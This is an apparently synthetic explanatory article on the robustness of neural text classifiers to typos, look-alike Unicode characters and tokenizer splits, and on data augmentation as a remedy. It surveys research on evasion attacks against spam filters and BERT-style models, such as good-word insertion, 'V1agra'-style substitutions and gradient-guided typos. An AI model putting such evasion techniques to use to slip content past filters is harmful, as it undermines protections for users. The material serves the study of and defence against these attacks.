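# Robustness of neural text classifiers to variation in input strings, and data augmentation as a remedy

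## Text classifiers, input variants and the meaning of robustness

A text classifier takes a string of characters and returns one label from a fixed list. The most familiar example is the spam filter, which labels an email or text message as either "spam" or "ham" (legitimate). Other classifiers sort film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, flag abusive comments, or search program code for security holes.

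People write the same thing in many ways. They mistype, abbreviate, or put a zero in place of an o, sometimes on purpose. Readers hardly notice these variations, but they can change a classifier's label. Robustness is the degree to which the label stays correct despite such variation. The usual remedy for poor robustness is data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of the training examples to the training data and keep the original labels. How well this works depends a good deal on the alterations considered and on whether one measures average or worst-case performance.

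### Fitting and testing a filter

A classifier is a function $f$ from a set of strings $X$ to a set of labels $Y$. A developer collects labelled examples $(x_1, y_1), (x_2, y_2), \dots$ and a training algorithm adjusts the function's numerical settings until its outputs match most of those labels. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls this the training stage and the later use on new, unlabelled inputs the deployment stage. After training and before deployment, the developer measures the classifier on a test set of labelled examples that the training algorithm never used.

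Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, built a small filter of this kind by fine-tuning DistilBERT, a compact neural language model. Their data came from the SMS Spam Collection, a public set of 5,574 text messages. They used 4,459 messages for training, 557 to choose between versions of the model, and the remaining 558 for testing. The filter labelled 551 of the 558 correctly, or 98.75%. Only 71 of the test messages were spam, so a program that labelled every message "not spam" would have scored 87%. The filter missed five of the 71 spam messages.

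The 98.75% is an estimate of how often the filter is right on messages from the same source as the SMS Spam Collection. It gives almost no information about how the filter handles forms of writing that are rare in that source. Suppose one message in a thousand has a digit in place of a letter, and the filter fails on every such message. This lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, and a test set of 558 messages will contain about half of one such message on average, so the developer sees nothing wrong. If spammers then start replacing letters with digits, most spam will get through, but the published test score will not change. Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, complained that most studies nevertheless judged models by accuracy on a standard test set, without examining which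 variations the set contained.

Choosing the test messages more carefully helps up to a point. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained their filters on Hotmail messages from before 1 May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 messages sent to different users the following week. This split exposes a filter that works only for certain users or only on older mail, but not weaknesses that senders will exploit only once the filter is running. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that nobody can know a filter's true effectiveness before deployment.

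### Variants that keep the label

A perturbation is an operation that turns a string $x$ into an altered string $x'$, called a variant. Let $c(x)$ be the correct label of $x$, which for spam is roughly the label a careful reader would give. The perturbation is label-preserving if $c(x') = c(x)$. Applying this definition requires a judgement about meaning, because it depends on the correct labels and not on the classifier's output.

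Variants can be accidental or deliberate. In *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) give "ncie" for "nice" as an example of swapped letters and "cl0sed" for "closed" as an example of a look-alike character. They note that people also misspell on purpose, for emphasis or to get past a content filter. Desai and colleagues replaced whole words with synonyms or with homophones such as "break" for "brake". Hummel and colleagues appended a harmless closing sentence to spam.

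Researchers often measure the size of an alteration by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Appending a sentence takes one insertion per character, and swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits.

| Level | Original | Variant | Edit distance | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | customer | cust0mer | 1 | same |
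| Character | nice | ncie | 2 | same |
| Word | win a big prize | win a large prize | 4 | same |
| Sentence | (a spam message) | the message plus "Thanks for your time." | 22 | same |
| Code | `for i in a: print(i)` | `for k in a: print(k)` | 2 | same |
| Word | this film is now worth seeing | this film is not worth seeing | 1 | **different** |
| Code | `while (i < n)` | `while (i <= n)` | 1 | **different** |

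In the last two rows, a one-letter edit turns a recommendation into a warning, and one added character can make a loop run past the end of an array with $n$ entries, a mistake that a classifier of insecure code should report. Adding a closing courtesy to a spam message takes 22 edits, but the message is still spam. Edit distance counts the edits between two strings, and it is at best a rough guide to whether they mean the same thing.

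Robustness is easier to define for images than for text. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat it as approximately true that a small enough change to an image leaves its correct label unchanged. Desai and colleagues note that a single pixel rarely matters much, whereas a single character can change the class of a text. A robustness test for strings therefore needs a set of allowed variants, usually written $B(x)$, and someone has to ensure that every variant keeps the original label. "All strings within one edit" is a convenient choice of $B(x)$ but a slightly wrong one, because a perfect classifier of film reviews would fail the test whenever changing "now" to "not" changed the correct label.

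### How many variants there are

Take a string of 50 letters from a 26-letter alphabet, and allow one edit.

Substituting one letter in a 50-letter string with one of the 25 other letters of the alphabet gives $50 \times 25 = 1{,}250$ variants. Deleting one letter gives at most 50, and fewer if the string has double letters, since removing either "l" from "hello" gives "helo".

Insertions need more care. There are 51 places to put a letter and 26 letters to put there, or 1,326 combinations, but some of them coincide: a second "l" placed before the "l" in "helo" gives the same string as one placed after it. To count each result once, ignore any insertion that repeats the letter immediately to its right. That leaves 25 choices at each of the 50 places with a letter to the right, and 26 at the end of the string, so $50 \times 25 + 26 = 1{,}276$ distinct insertions. The total is at most

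$$1{,}250 + 50 + 1{,}276 = 2{,}576 .$$

For a string of $n$ characters over an alphabet of $k$ symbols, the same reasoning gives at most $n(2k-1) + k$ variants. A 160-character text message written with the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard has up to 30,335 variants.

Allowing two edits produces far more variants. Two substitutions at different positions give $1{,}225 \times 25^2 = 765{,}625$ versions of the 50-letter string, and two insertions give 830,051. Combinations of an insertion with a substitution bring the total for an ordinary string to about three million. A computer can try every one-edit variant of every message in a modest test set, since 558 messages of 50 letters require 1.4 million runs of the classifier. Trying every two-edit variant would require well over a billion runs, and real messages are usually longer.

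### Four ways to keep score

Let the test set contain $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i].$$

Accuracy under random variation applies a randomly drawn perturbation to each input first. Since one draw may be lucky, testers often make several. With $R$ random variants $x_i^{(1)}, \dots, x_i^{(R)}$ of each input,

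$$A_{\text{rand}} = \frac{1}{NR}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i^{(r)}) = y_i].$$

Desai and colleagues, for instance, averaged three runs. The figure depends heavily on how the typos are randomly chosen. They never altered very common words such as "the", reasoning that these words contribute little to the meaning and that most models give them little weight. Spreading the typos evenly over the text would probably have produced milder results.

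Worst-case accuracy gives credit for an input only if the classifier is right on every allowed variant, where $B(x_i)$ includes $x_i$ itself:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} \mathbf{1}[f(x') = y_i].$$

If the filter misclassifies three of a message's 2,576 variants, it scores an average of 99.9% on that message under the random measure and 0% under the worst-case measure.

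Computing the minimum exactly means checking all of $B(x_i)$, which is rarely affordable. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on image classifiers, describes the exact value as intractable in general. Testers therefore run a search that tries to find one bad variant $x_i^*$ for each input, and report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs for which the search succeeds:

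$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x_i^*) \neq y_i]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]}.$$

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues relate attack success rate (ASR) to accuracy. If the search attacks only inputs that the classifier gets right, accuracy after the attack equals $A_{\text{clean}} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$, where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy before the attack. For example, if a classifier is right on 400 of 500 inputs and the search makes it misclassify 300 of those 400, the attack success rate is 75% and accuracy after the attack is $0.8 \times 0.25 = 20\%$.

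Papers do not all divide by the same number when computing such figures. *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) divides by the whole test set, which would turn the 75% in the example into 60%. More importantly, a search can miss a bad variant, so accuracy after an attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains. A stronger search may lower the measured accuracy.

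Testing a classifier on a few edits chosen in advance measures neither its average nor its worst-case robustness. Hummel and colleagues took a small set of spam messages, made character substitutions such as "netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer", added stray spaces and a polite ending, and found that no message flipped from spam to ham. The result is mildly encouraging, but only for those edits on those messages. They ran no automated search for edits that would flip the label, and they present the experiment as a controlled check rather than an attack.

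### Spammers and the first learned filters

The problem is older than neural text classifiers. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a survey of spam from 2002 and 2003, describes how it began. Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", and simple rules caught it. When filters began to scan message bodies for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra", or broke up words with meaningless formatting codes invisible to the reader. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported that the programmer John Graham-Cumming listed more of these tricks, including "V1agra" and "V i a g r a", at a conference at MIT in January 2003.

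By then many filters learned from examples. The most popular type, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and labels the message spam if the sum passes a threshold:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{ham})} + \sum_{j} \log\frac{P(w_j \mid \text{spam})}{P(w_j \mid \text{ham})} > t .$$

Under this formula, a sender can lower the sum by disguising words that contribute positive terms or by adding words typical of honest mail, which contribute negative ones. Graham (2003) wrote in *So Far, So Good* that the only ways past such a filter were to use more good words or fewer bad ones. His own filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam.

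In 2004 several researchers set out to test this. Graham-Cumming attacked his own filter, POPFile, and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, recounts the result. When he added random words, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. When he sent 10,000 messages to one user and used hidden images to learn which had arrived, a second learning program could pick out a short list of words that worked. He judged the method impractical, and blocking remote images defeats it. (His title uses "poisoning" for attacks that NIST now calls evasion, because they alter inputs to a finished classifier. NIST keeps "poisoning" for attacks during training.)

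In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu added common English words to a single short spam message, producing 1,000 versions for each number of added words. With 100 added words, the filter SpamBayes labelled 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and was unsure about the other 57. Another filter, CRM114, caught every version, however many words were added. Graham-Cumming later passed on the criticism that the messages in the SpamBayes test had very little header information, which real filters use heavily.

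In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of their 481 spam messages. When an adversary with full knowledge of the filter could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481, an attack success rate of 100%. When the adversary could only replace words with synonyms, it missed 408. A filter designed to anticipate these attacks missed 93 messages with added words and 164 with synonyms, but it was designed using complete knowledge of the adversary's costs and strategy. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that such complete knowledge is unlikely in practice.

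Lowd and Meek needed less knowledge, as they only sent test messages to a filter and observed the labels. This gave them lists of good words, of which 30 were enough to get half of the blocked spam through. Frequent retraining seemed to help against the attack. Researchers gave neural models comparable attention much later. Sperduti and Moreo trace the revival of interest partly to studies from 2018 and 2019, which found that various models performed noticeably worse on misspelt text.

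## What a small edit does to the input a network receives

A neural network calculates with numbers, so a neural text classifier first has to turn its input string into numbers. A program called the tokenizer cuts the string $x$ into units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words, characters or bytes. Every token in the tokenizer's vocabulary has a number, and that number picks out a row of a table $E$. The row is a vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers. The rest of the network, $g$, combines the vectors into a label:

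$$x \to (t_1, \dots, t_m) \to (E_{t_1}, \dots, E_{t_m}) \to g(E_{t_1}, \dots, E_{t_m}).$$

Training adjusts $E$ and $g$ but normally does not change the tokenizer. The token numbers are arbitrary, and two tokens with similar spellings can have quite different vectors. How much a one-letter edit changes the network's input therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits the edited word.

### One misspelt word in three designs

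Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, replaced about 5% of the characters in a film-review sentence ending in "human nature" with characters from neighbouring keys, which turned "nature" into "natuee". They ran both versions through WordPiece, the tokenizer used by the language model BERT. The table shows the WordPiece output for this word, alongside the input that a word-level model and a byte-level model would receive.

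| Input unit | "nature" | "natuee" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | `nature` | `[UNK]` |
| Subword (WordPiece) | `nature` | `nat`, `##ue`, `##e` |
| Byte | 110 97 116 117 114 101 | 110 97 116 117 101 101 |

Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, a guide for software developers, explains that a word-level tokenizer has a list of whole words and maps everything else to a single "unknown" token. All misspellings therefore share one vector. If one reviewer writes "terribel" and another "wonderfull", the network receives the same input at that position and must work out the label from the rest of the review.

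A subword tokenizer keeps common words whole and splits the others into fragments. WordPiece works from left to right, each time taking the longest matching piece in its vocabulary, so "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". This works well for ordinary rare words such as "communicates", which becomes "communicate" and "s", because both pieces have useful vectors. But the vectors for "nat", "ue" and "e" come from other words, and Kumar and colleagues argue that combining them does not give anything close to "nature". In the full sentence, four wrong characters replaced four of the 13 original tokens with eight new ones. For example, "rather", typed as "rathee", became "rat" and "hee".

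A byte-level model receives six numbers for "nature" and six for "natuee", and five of them are the same. It has to assemble every word from its letters, so it may well arrive at nearly the same result for both, though this depends on its training.

Different subword tokenizers break the same typo in different places. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) show that "doctro" becomes "doc" and "tro" in the multilingual version of BERT, "doct" and "ro" in OpenAI's GPT-4o, and "do", "ct" and "ro" in Meta's Llama 3.2, though all three have "doctor" as a single token. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), inserting an "f" into "development" produces "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment". An extra letter at the end of a word tends to do less harm. WordPiece splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and "robustnesss" into the same two tokens plus "s".

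Benamar and colleagues (2022) measured how far such pieces lie from the intended word. According to Sperduti and Moreo, Benamar's team took 100 misspelt words from each of three French text collections and compared their vectors with those of the correct forms in two French versions of BERT. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average similarity was 0.19 for legal text, 0.27 for emails and 0.39 for medical text.

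### Capitals, spaces and look-alike letters

Many tokenizers have several tokens for the same common word. OpenAI warns users that "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may have different encodings. The programmer Willison shows that in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, "The" is token 464, while "the" with a leading space is token 262. The network has to learn from examples that the two mean the same, and it has plenty of examples for common words. Some versions of BERT convert all text to lower case first, so capitalization does not change the input their network receives.

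A misplaced space can change the input more. When the space in the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days) moves one letter to the right, giving "güns ayısı", the multilingual BERT tokenizer returns "gün", "s", "ay" and "ısı". The token "ay" is also the Turkish word for "month".

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, allows edits that a reader cannot see. The Latin "o" is one byte, 111, while the Cyrillic "о", which looks the same on screen, is two bytes, 208 and 190. A zero-width space takes three bytes and is invisible. The letter "é" can be encoded as a single character or as an "e" followed by an accent. Such edits can make WordPiece replace a whole word with the unknown token, which it does if any part of the word has no match in the vocabulary, according to Hugging Face's *WordPiece tokenization*.

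Altıntaş and colleagues measured how much such changes reduce accuracy. They trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) with the same architecture and the same sources of text, but each with a different tokenizer. The models then answered easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, in original and altered forms. The falls in accuracy are relative, so a fall from 90% to 81% counts as 10%. Look-alike letters in English questions lowered accuracy by 11% on average, with a range from 3% to 28%. Zero-width characters lowered it by 24% in Farsi and did not lower it in Chinese.

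Changes of style that run through a whole question did far more damage. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the loss was 6% for all lower case, 21% for capitals, and 63% each for spaced-out and hyphenated text. Decorative Unicode alphabets, such as letters in circles, caused an average loss of 59% over the 14 models. The exception, at only 9%, was the model with the tokenizer of Meta's XGLM, which first converts such letters to plain ones. Punctuation also mattered. All 14 models matched the unit `m^3` to "volume", but only eight did so when it had dollar signs around it, as in mathematical typesetting, and only two when the 3 was also in braces.

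### Which typos do most damage

For a single typo, the choice of word matters a great deal. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, trained BERT to sort sentences from film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and tested it on the 872 development sentences of a standard collection. For each word $w_i$ in a sentence with correct label $y$, they computed the gradient of the model's error $\mathcal{L}$,

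$$\mathcal{G}(w_i) = \nabla_{w_i}\mathcal{L}(w_i, y),$$

which measures how strongly a small change in the word's vector would change the error. They called words with large gradients informative. Their program put typos into the most informative word, the least informative word or a random one. It tried several typos for the chosen word, stopped if one changed the label, and otherwise kept the best candidate and continued up to a limit.

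| Typos allowed | Accuracy, informative words | Accuracy, uninformative words | Accuracy, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 87.2% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 83.9% | 39.3% |

A single well-placed typo did more harm than ten poorly placed ones. The first column of typo results levels off because the program keeps returning to words it has already misspelt. For the last column, the words were chosen at random, but the program still searched for a harmful typo in each, so the column doesn't measure accuracy under random variation. That search is probably why the figure ends up below the 50% expected from guessing.

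Sun and colleagues also compared kinds of typo and found that hitting a wrong key hurt most and inserting an extra letter hurt least. They attribute the difference to the resulting pieces, since a wrong key produces rare strings such as "9wn" for "own", while "applee" still begins with "apple". In one review, the program changed "inspire" to "inspird", which WordPiece splits into "ins", "pi" and "rd".

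People are more likely to miss the typos that do most damage to BERT, those in informative words, than typos in uninformative words such as "it". Ten volunteers had three seconds per sentence to spot any error in 100 sentences. With up to five typos per sentence in informative words, they found errors in about 19 sentences. With up to five in uninformative words, they found errors in about 41.

The program chose these typos in informative words to defeat BERT, so they were a milder test for any other model. With five typos allowed, a classifier using GloVe word vectors fell only from 85.4% to 75.8%, but this doesn't show that the older word-vector models were more robust.

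Randomly placed typos also hurt BERT if there are enough of them. Kumar and colleagues replaced a fixed share of characters with neighbouring keys and measured F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) with recall (the share of items to be found that the model flags). On one set of film reviews, F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.80 with 5% of characters wrong and to 0.70 with 10%. On another set, it fell from 0.93 to 0.79 and then to 0.62. These typo rates are high, since at 5% nearly a quarter of five-letter words contain an error. But they added the typos before splitting the data into training and test sets, so BERT did worse even though it had trained on text with the same rate of typos.

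These results are for a model from 2018. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a comparison of large language models in translation, in which GPT-4 handled misspellings best and came close to human readers. Size alone seems to help less. When Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with the same tokenizer, accuracy fell by an average of 26%, 26% and 22% respectively.

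### Spam and other texts with many clues

In a small test of the 2026 spam filter of Hummel and colleagues, no edited spam message was reclassified as ham. This is a little surprising, because the filter's model, DistilBERT, uses WordPiece as BERT does, and "cust0mer" is not a normal word in either model's vocabulary. Hummel and colleagues added the substitutions, the spaces and the polite ending one after another, and recorded the filter's spam probability after each step. For most of the messages they display, the probability changed only slightly and stayed high.

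In one case, however, the character substitutions made the filter catch a spam message it had missed, raising the spam probability from near 0 to near 1. When Hummel and colleagues added a step to normalise the text, the probability fell back to near 0 and the filter missed the message again. They do not explain the jump. Perhaps the altered words resembled odd spellings in the spam used for training, but one message is not enough to tell.

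The most likely reason the filter is generally stable is that a spam message contains many clues. A text that begins "WINNER!!" and later gives a claim code is still obviously spam with one word damaged, whereas a one-sentence film review may depend on a single adjective. Older evidence fits this explanation. Sperduti and Moreo describe experiments by Agarwal and colleagues (2007), who sorted news and forum texts by topic with pre-neural classifiers and found that errors in up to 40% of the words did less harm than expected. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) reports a similar result for BioBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text, which sorted 103 abstracts into three topics. Correcting mild spelling damage brought no real benefit, though 103 abstracts are too few to reveal a small benefit.

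### Characters and bytes as input

If splitting words into pieces causes the problem, a model can instead read characters, as Google's CANINE does, or bytes, as its ByT5 does. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) trained CANINE and three subword models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are, then replaced 10% of the characters at random. CANINE kept 70% of its original score, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. Tao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tokenization, since changing one character disturbs 4 to 10 times as many tokens as dropping a whole word.

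The results from Altıntaş and colleagues' matched models are less favorable to byte input. The table shows the relative fall in accuracy on English questions.

| Change | GPT-2 tokenizer | ByT5 bytes | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 8% | 6% | 14% |
| Neighbouring keys | 20% | 19% | 18% |
| Other typos | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| Missing characters | 9% | 9% | 13% |
| Missing spaces | 16% | 18% | 17% |
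| Look-alike letters | 13% | 6% | 11% |
| Decorative alphabets | 60% | 58% | 59% |

In English, bytes and GPT-2's subwords are about equally robust, except to look-alike letters. Bytes did better in Turkish, where words carry long chains of endings. Typos there lowered accuracy by 11% with bytes and 22% with GPT-2's tokenizer. TokenMonster, a subword tokenizer, was the most robust of the 14 tokenizers overall. Its design limits the number of ways the same word can be tokenized, but it also had the lowest accuracy on unaltered questions.

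The comparison puts bytes at a disadvantage. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is 100 gigabytes of text for bytes but 216 to 477 gigabytes for the other tokenizers. This gap reflects the main drawback of bytes, which is that they need more tokens for the same text. ByT5 uses 4.4 tokens per English word and 7.7 per Farsi word, against 1.15 and 1.53 for multilingual BERT. A 160-character text message is 160 tokens in bytes but only about 40 by OpenAI's rule of thumb of four characters per token. Most layers of a standard network then do four times as much work, and the attention layers, which compare every position with every other, make 25,600 comparisons instead of 1,600. Some newer designs reduce this computation by learning to group bytes into longer units inside the network.

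Researchers have also converted trained subword models to byte models, which avoids training from scratch. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted a Llama model with three billion parameters, then trained both versions further on altered text. On text with spaces between the characters, the subword model's accuracy remained at 46.6% after ten passes through the training data, while the byte model's rose from 48.8% to 56.1%. The byte model also kept its accuracy of about 74% on clean text, while the subword model lost almost two points. The choice of input unit can therefore limit what data augmentation achieves, at least for this perturbation. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reported a conversion at 27 billion parameters. The score on Chinese character-editing and spelling tasks rose from 54.4% to 64.0%, but the model lost some of its knowledge about Chinese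 characters, and its outputs were two to four times as long.

Other proposals keep subwords and change the vectors. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gives each token $t$ the average of its usual vector and a second one computed from its spelling:

$$e(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e_{\text{tok}}(t) + e_{\text{chars}}(t)\right).$$

Tokens with similar spellings then start with partly similar vectors, and the sequence stays the same length. However, the tokenizer still splits "natuee" into three pieces, and the letter positions restart in each piece. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) tested a related idea on 110 prompts, each with and without a one-character typo. On every overall measure, the typos changed the model's output less than they did with ordinary vectors, but the test covered only one training run of a small model.

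Training can also keep the tokenizer and the vectors but vary how words are split, so that the network receives the same word in different pieces. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), this raised a tiny model's accuracy on questions with neighbouring-key errors from 29% to 41%, but lowered its overall accuracy from 37.5% to 36.2%. The 29% and 41% are consistent with 12 and 17 correct answers out of 41, so the gain may come from five questions.

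### Why removing the tokenizer is not enough

Character-level models had trouble with misspellings from the start. Belinkov and Bisk (2018) added artificial misspellings to the input of character-based and subword translation systems, and every system translated much worse. Deliberately chosen misspellings can also defeat character-level classifiers.

Some edits are large even in bytes. In the mathematical double-struck alphabet, each letter of "doctor" takes four bytes, so the word grows from six bytes to 24 and shares no bytes with the original. Other edits produce a different, correctly spelt word. Changing "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week led six of the 14 models of Altıntaş and colleagues to a wrong answer, although each word was a single token with its own vector. No choice of input unit can fix that, so the network has to use the context.

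A byte-level classifier cannot simply ignore small changes either. Changing "now" to "not" in a film review can reverse the correct label, while changing "nature" to "natuee" leaves it the same, though each edit alters only one byte. The classifier can learn the difference only from its training examples, and carefully edited text contains very few words like "natuee".

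## How training on altered copies changes a classifier

### What the training data leave open

To train a classifier, a developer chooses a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The training algorithm then looks for settings $\theta$ that make the average loss small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell(f_\theta(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f_\theta(x_N), y_N)}{N}.$$

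Only the $N$ training strings enter this formula. Two classifiers that give the same outputs on all of them have the same loss, even if one treats "natuee" like "nature" and the other treats it like gibberish. A test set from the same edited text will not distinguish them either. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many classifiers that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. It found that such classifiers can behave very differently on other data, with examples from image recognition, medicine and language processing.

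Training the same model twice on the same data often produces classifiers with different faults, so misleading clues in the data don't fully explain those faults. D'Amour and colleagues accept that the best classifier for a source sometimes has to use such a clue, but in that case both runs should share the same faults. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT 100 times on the same examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary sentences was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. On pairs with subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The classifiers that did better on these pairs used grammar, while the others nearly ignored word order. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation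 Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the runs differed only in the random starting values of the last layer and the random grouping of examples.

Some of the functions that fit the training data rely on surface features that happen to correlate with the label. If most spam in a collection is in capitals, a network can classify most of it correctly from the capitals alone. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why training tends not to get past such features. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, their loss is close to zero, so little error signal remains to push it towards better features, and it memorises the exceptions instead.

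A feature can accompany a label without the classifier using it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) found ten surface features that went with particular labels in the data McCoy and colleagues had used, such as the word "never" in pairs of contradictory sentences. They had a language model edit out each feature while keeping the meaning, then measured how much the classifier's output changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten features, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same design, relied on six. They ran the same test on 13 words and phrases that went with particular labels in film reviews, and BERT's output hardly changed for any of them. How much a classifier depends on surface features therefore varies with the task and the model.

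### A spam filter with one clue

The effect of adding copies is easiest to see in a model small enough to work by hand. Suppose a filter has a bias of $-2$ and a weight of $3$ on the word "free". It adds these up to a score $s$ and converts the score to a spam probability,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

A message with "free" scores $-2+3=1$, which gives a spam probability of 0.73. If the spammer writes "fr3e" instead, and no training message contained that string, its weight is still at its starting value of 0. The score is then $-2$, the spam probability is 0.12, and the message gets through. A weight of $-5$ or $+5$ on "fr3e" would have fitted the training data equally well, because no training message's score depends on it.

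Now the developer adds a spam message with "fr3e" in place of "free" and keeps the label. For this kind of model, each training update changes the weight of a word in the message by a step size times $(y-p)$, where $y$ is 1 for spam and 0 for honest mail, and $p$ is the model's predicted probability of spam. With a step size of 1 and the bias held fixed, the weight changes as follows.

| Updates on the copy | Weight on "fr3e" | Score | Spam probability |
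|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.88 | −1.12 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.63 | −0.37 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3.01 | 1.01 | 0.73 |

After five updates, the filter treats "fr3e" like "free". If the developer alters only spam, more updates will keep raising the weight of "fr3e", because no legitimate training message contains it, and the filter will learn that "fr3e" always means spam. If the original weights fit the data exactly, 73% of the training messages with "free" were spam and the rest were legitimate. Altering all of these messages, including the legitimate ones, makes the weight of "fr3e" settle at 3.

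Neural models readily learn to use an alteration as a clue to a text's label. In *Interpreting the Robustness of Neural NLP Models to Textual Perturbations*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2021) labelled texts at random, altered only texts with one of the two labels, and tested whether four models learned to predict the label from the alteration. All four did when every text with that label was altered. On film reviews, digits in place of letters were the easiest alteration to learn from on average, and misplaced spaces were the hardest.

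The improved filter still fails on "f-ree", which has a weight of 0, so the probability is 0.12 again. With 95 keyboard characters, the formula for counting one-edit variants gives up to 851 for "free" alone, and this filter would need an altered training copy with each one. The filter is also far more fragile than the DistilBERT spam filter of Hummel and colleagues, which can use more than one clue in a message.

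### What a network can add

In a neural network, many words share weights, so an update on one string can change the output for others. If the filter gives weights to pairs of neighbouring characters instead of whole words, "fr3e" consists of "fr", "r3" and "3e". Training on spam copies with "fr3e" raises all three weights, which also helps the filter catch "fr3ebies", a string it has never seen. It doesn't help with "f-ree", which has none of these pairs, and it makes "thr3e" look more like spam because that string contains "r3" and "3e".

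A network with several layers could learn the more useful rule that a 3 between letters often stands for an e. If the altered copies contain "cr3dit", "off3r" and "w3b" as well as "fr3e", this rule reduces the loss on all of them, whereas memorising needs a separate correction for each. More varied copies would probably favour the rule, but a network that memorised every altered word would have the same training loss as one that learned the rule.

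Zhang and colleagues found that, across models and perturbations, augmentation helped more when the model could more easily learn to detect the perturbation. The rank correlation between detectability and gain, which is 1 for identical orderings, was between 0.75 and 0.85 on three collections of text. The easily detected perturbations also hurt an ordinary model most, so augmentation may have helped more partly because there was more accuracy to recover. Zhang and colleagues think this doesn't fully explain the pattern, but they acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link between detectability and robustness.

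### The objective and the training loop

Augmentation changes the quantity that training minimises. Let $P$ be a probability distribution over perturbations $\tau$, one of which leaves the string alone. The augmented objective is the average loss over both the examples and the perturbations:

$$L_{\text{aug}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(\tau(x_i)), y_i)\big].$$

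The label $y_i$ is the same for every $\tau$. Because the objective averages over perturbations, a variant that $P$ produces once in a thousand draws gets a weight of one thousandth, however badly the classifier does on it. The objective therefore matches accuracy under random variation much more closely than worst-case accuracy. Adversarial training replaces the average with a maximum.

Namysl, Behnke and Köhler (2020), in *NAT*, used a common special case. They trained systems that mark names of people and places in text, with one altered copy $\tilde{x}$ of each sentence $x$:

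$$L(x,y) + \alpha\, L(\tilde{x},y).$$

With $\alpha = 1$, their choice, originals and copies count equally, as if $P$ altered half of all examples.

In practice, a program cannot average over every perturbation, so it draws samples. One round of training goes like this.

1. Take a small batch of labelled strings from the training set.
2. For each string, decide at random whether to alter it. The probability of doing so is the share of altered examples.
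3. If so, draw a perturbation. The perturbation rate sets how many characters or words it changes.
4. Tokenize the result and attach the original label.
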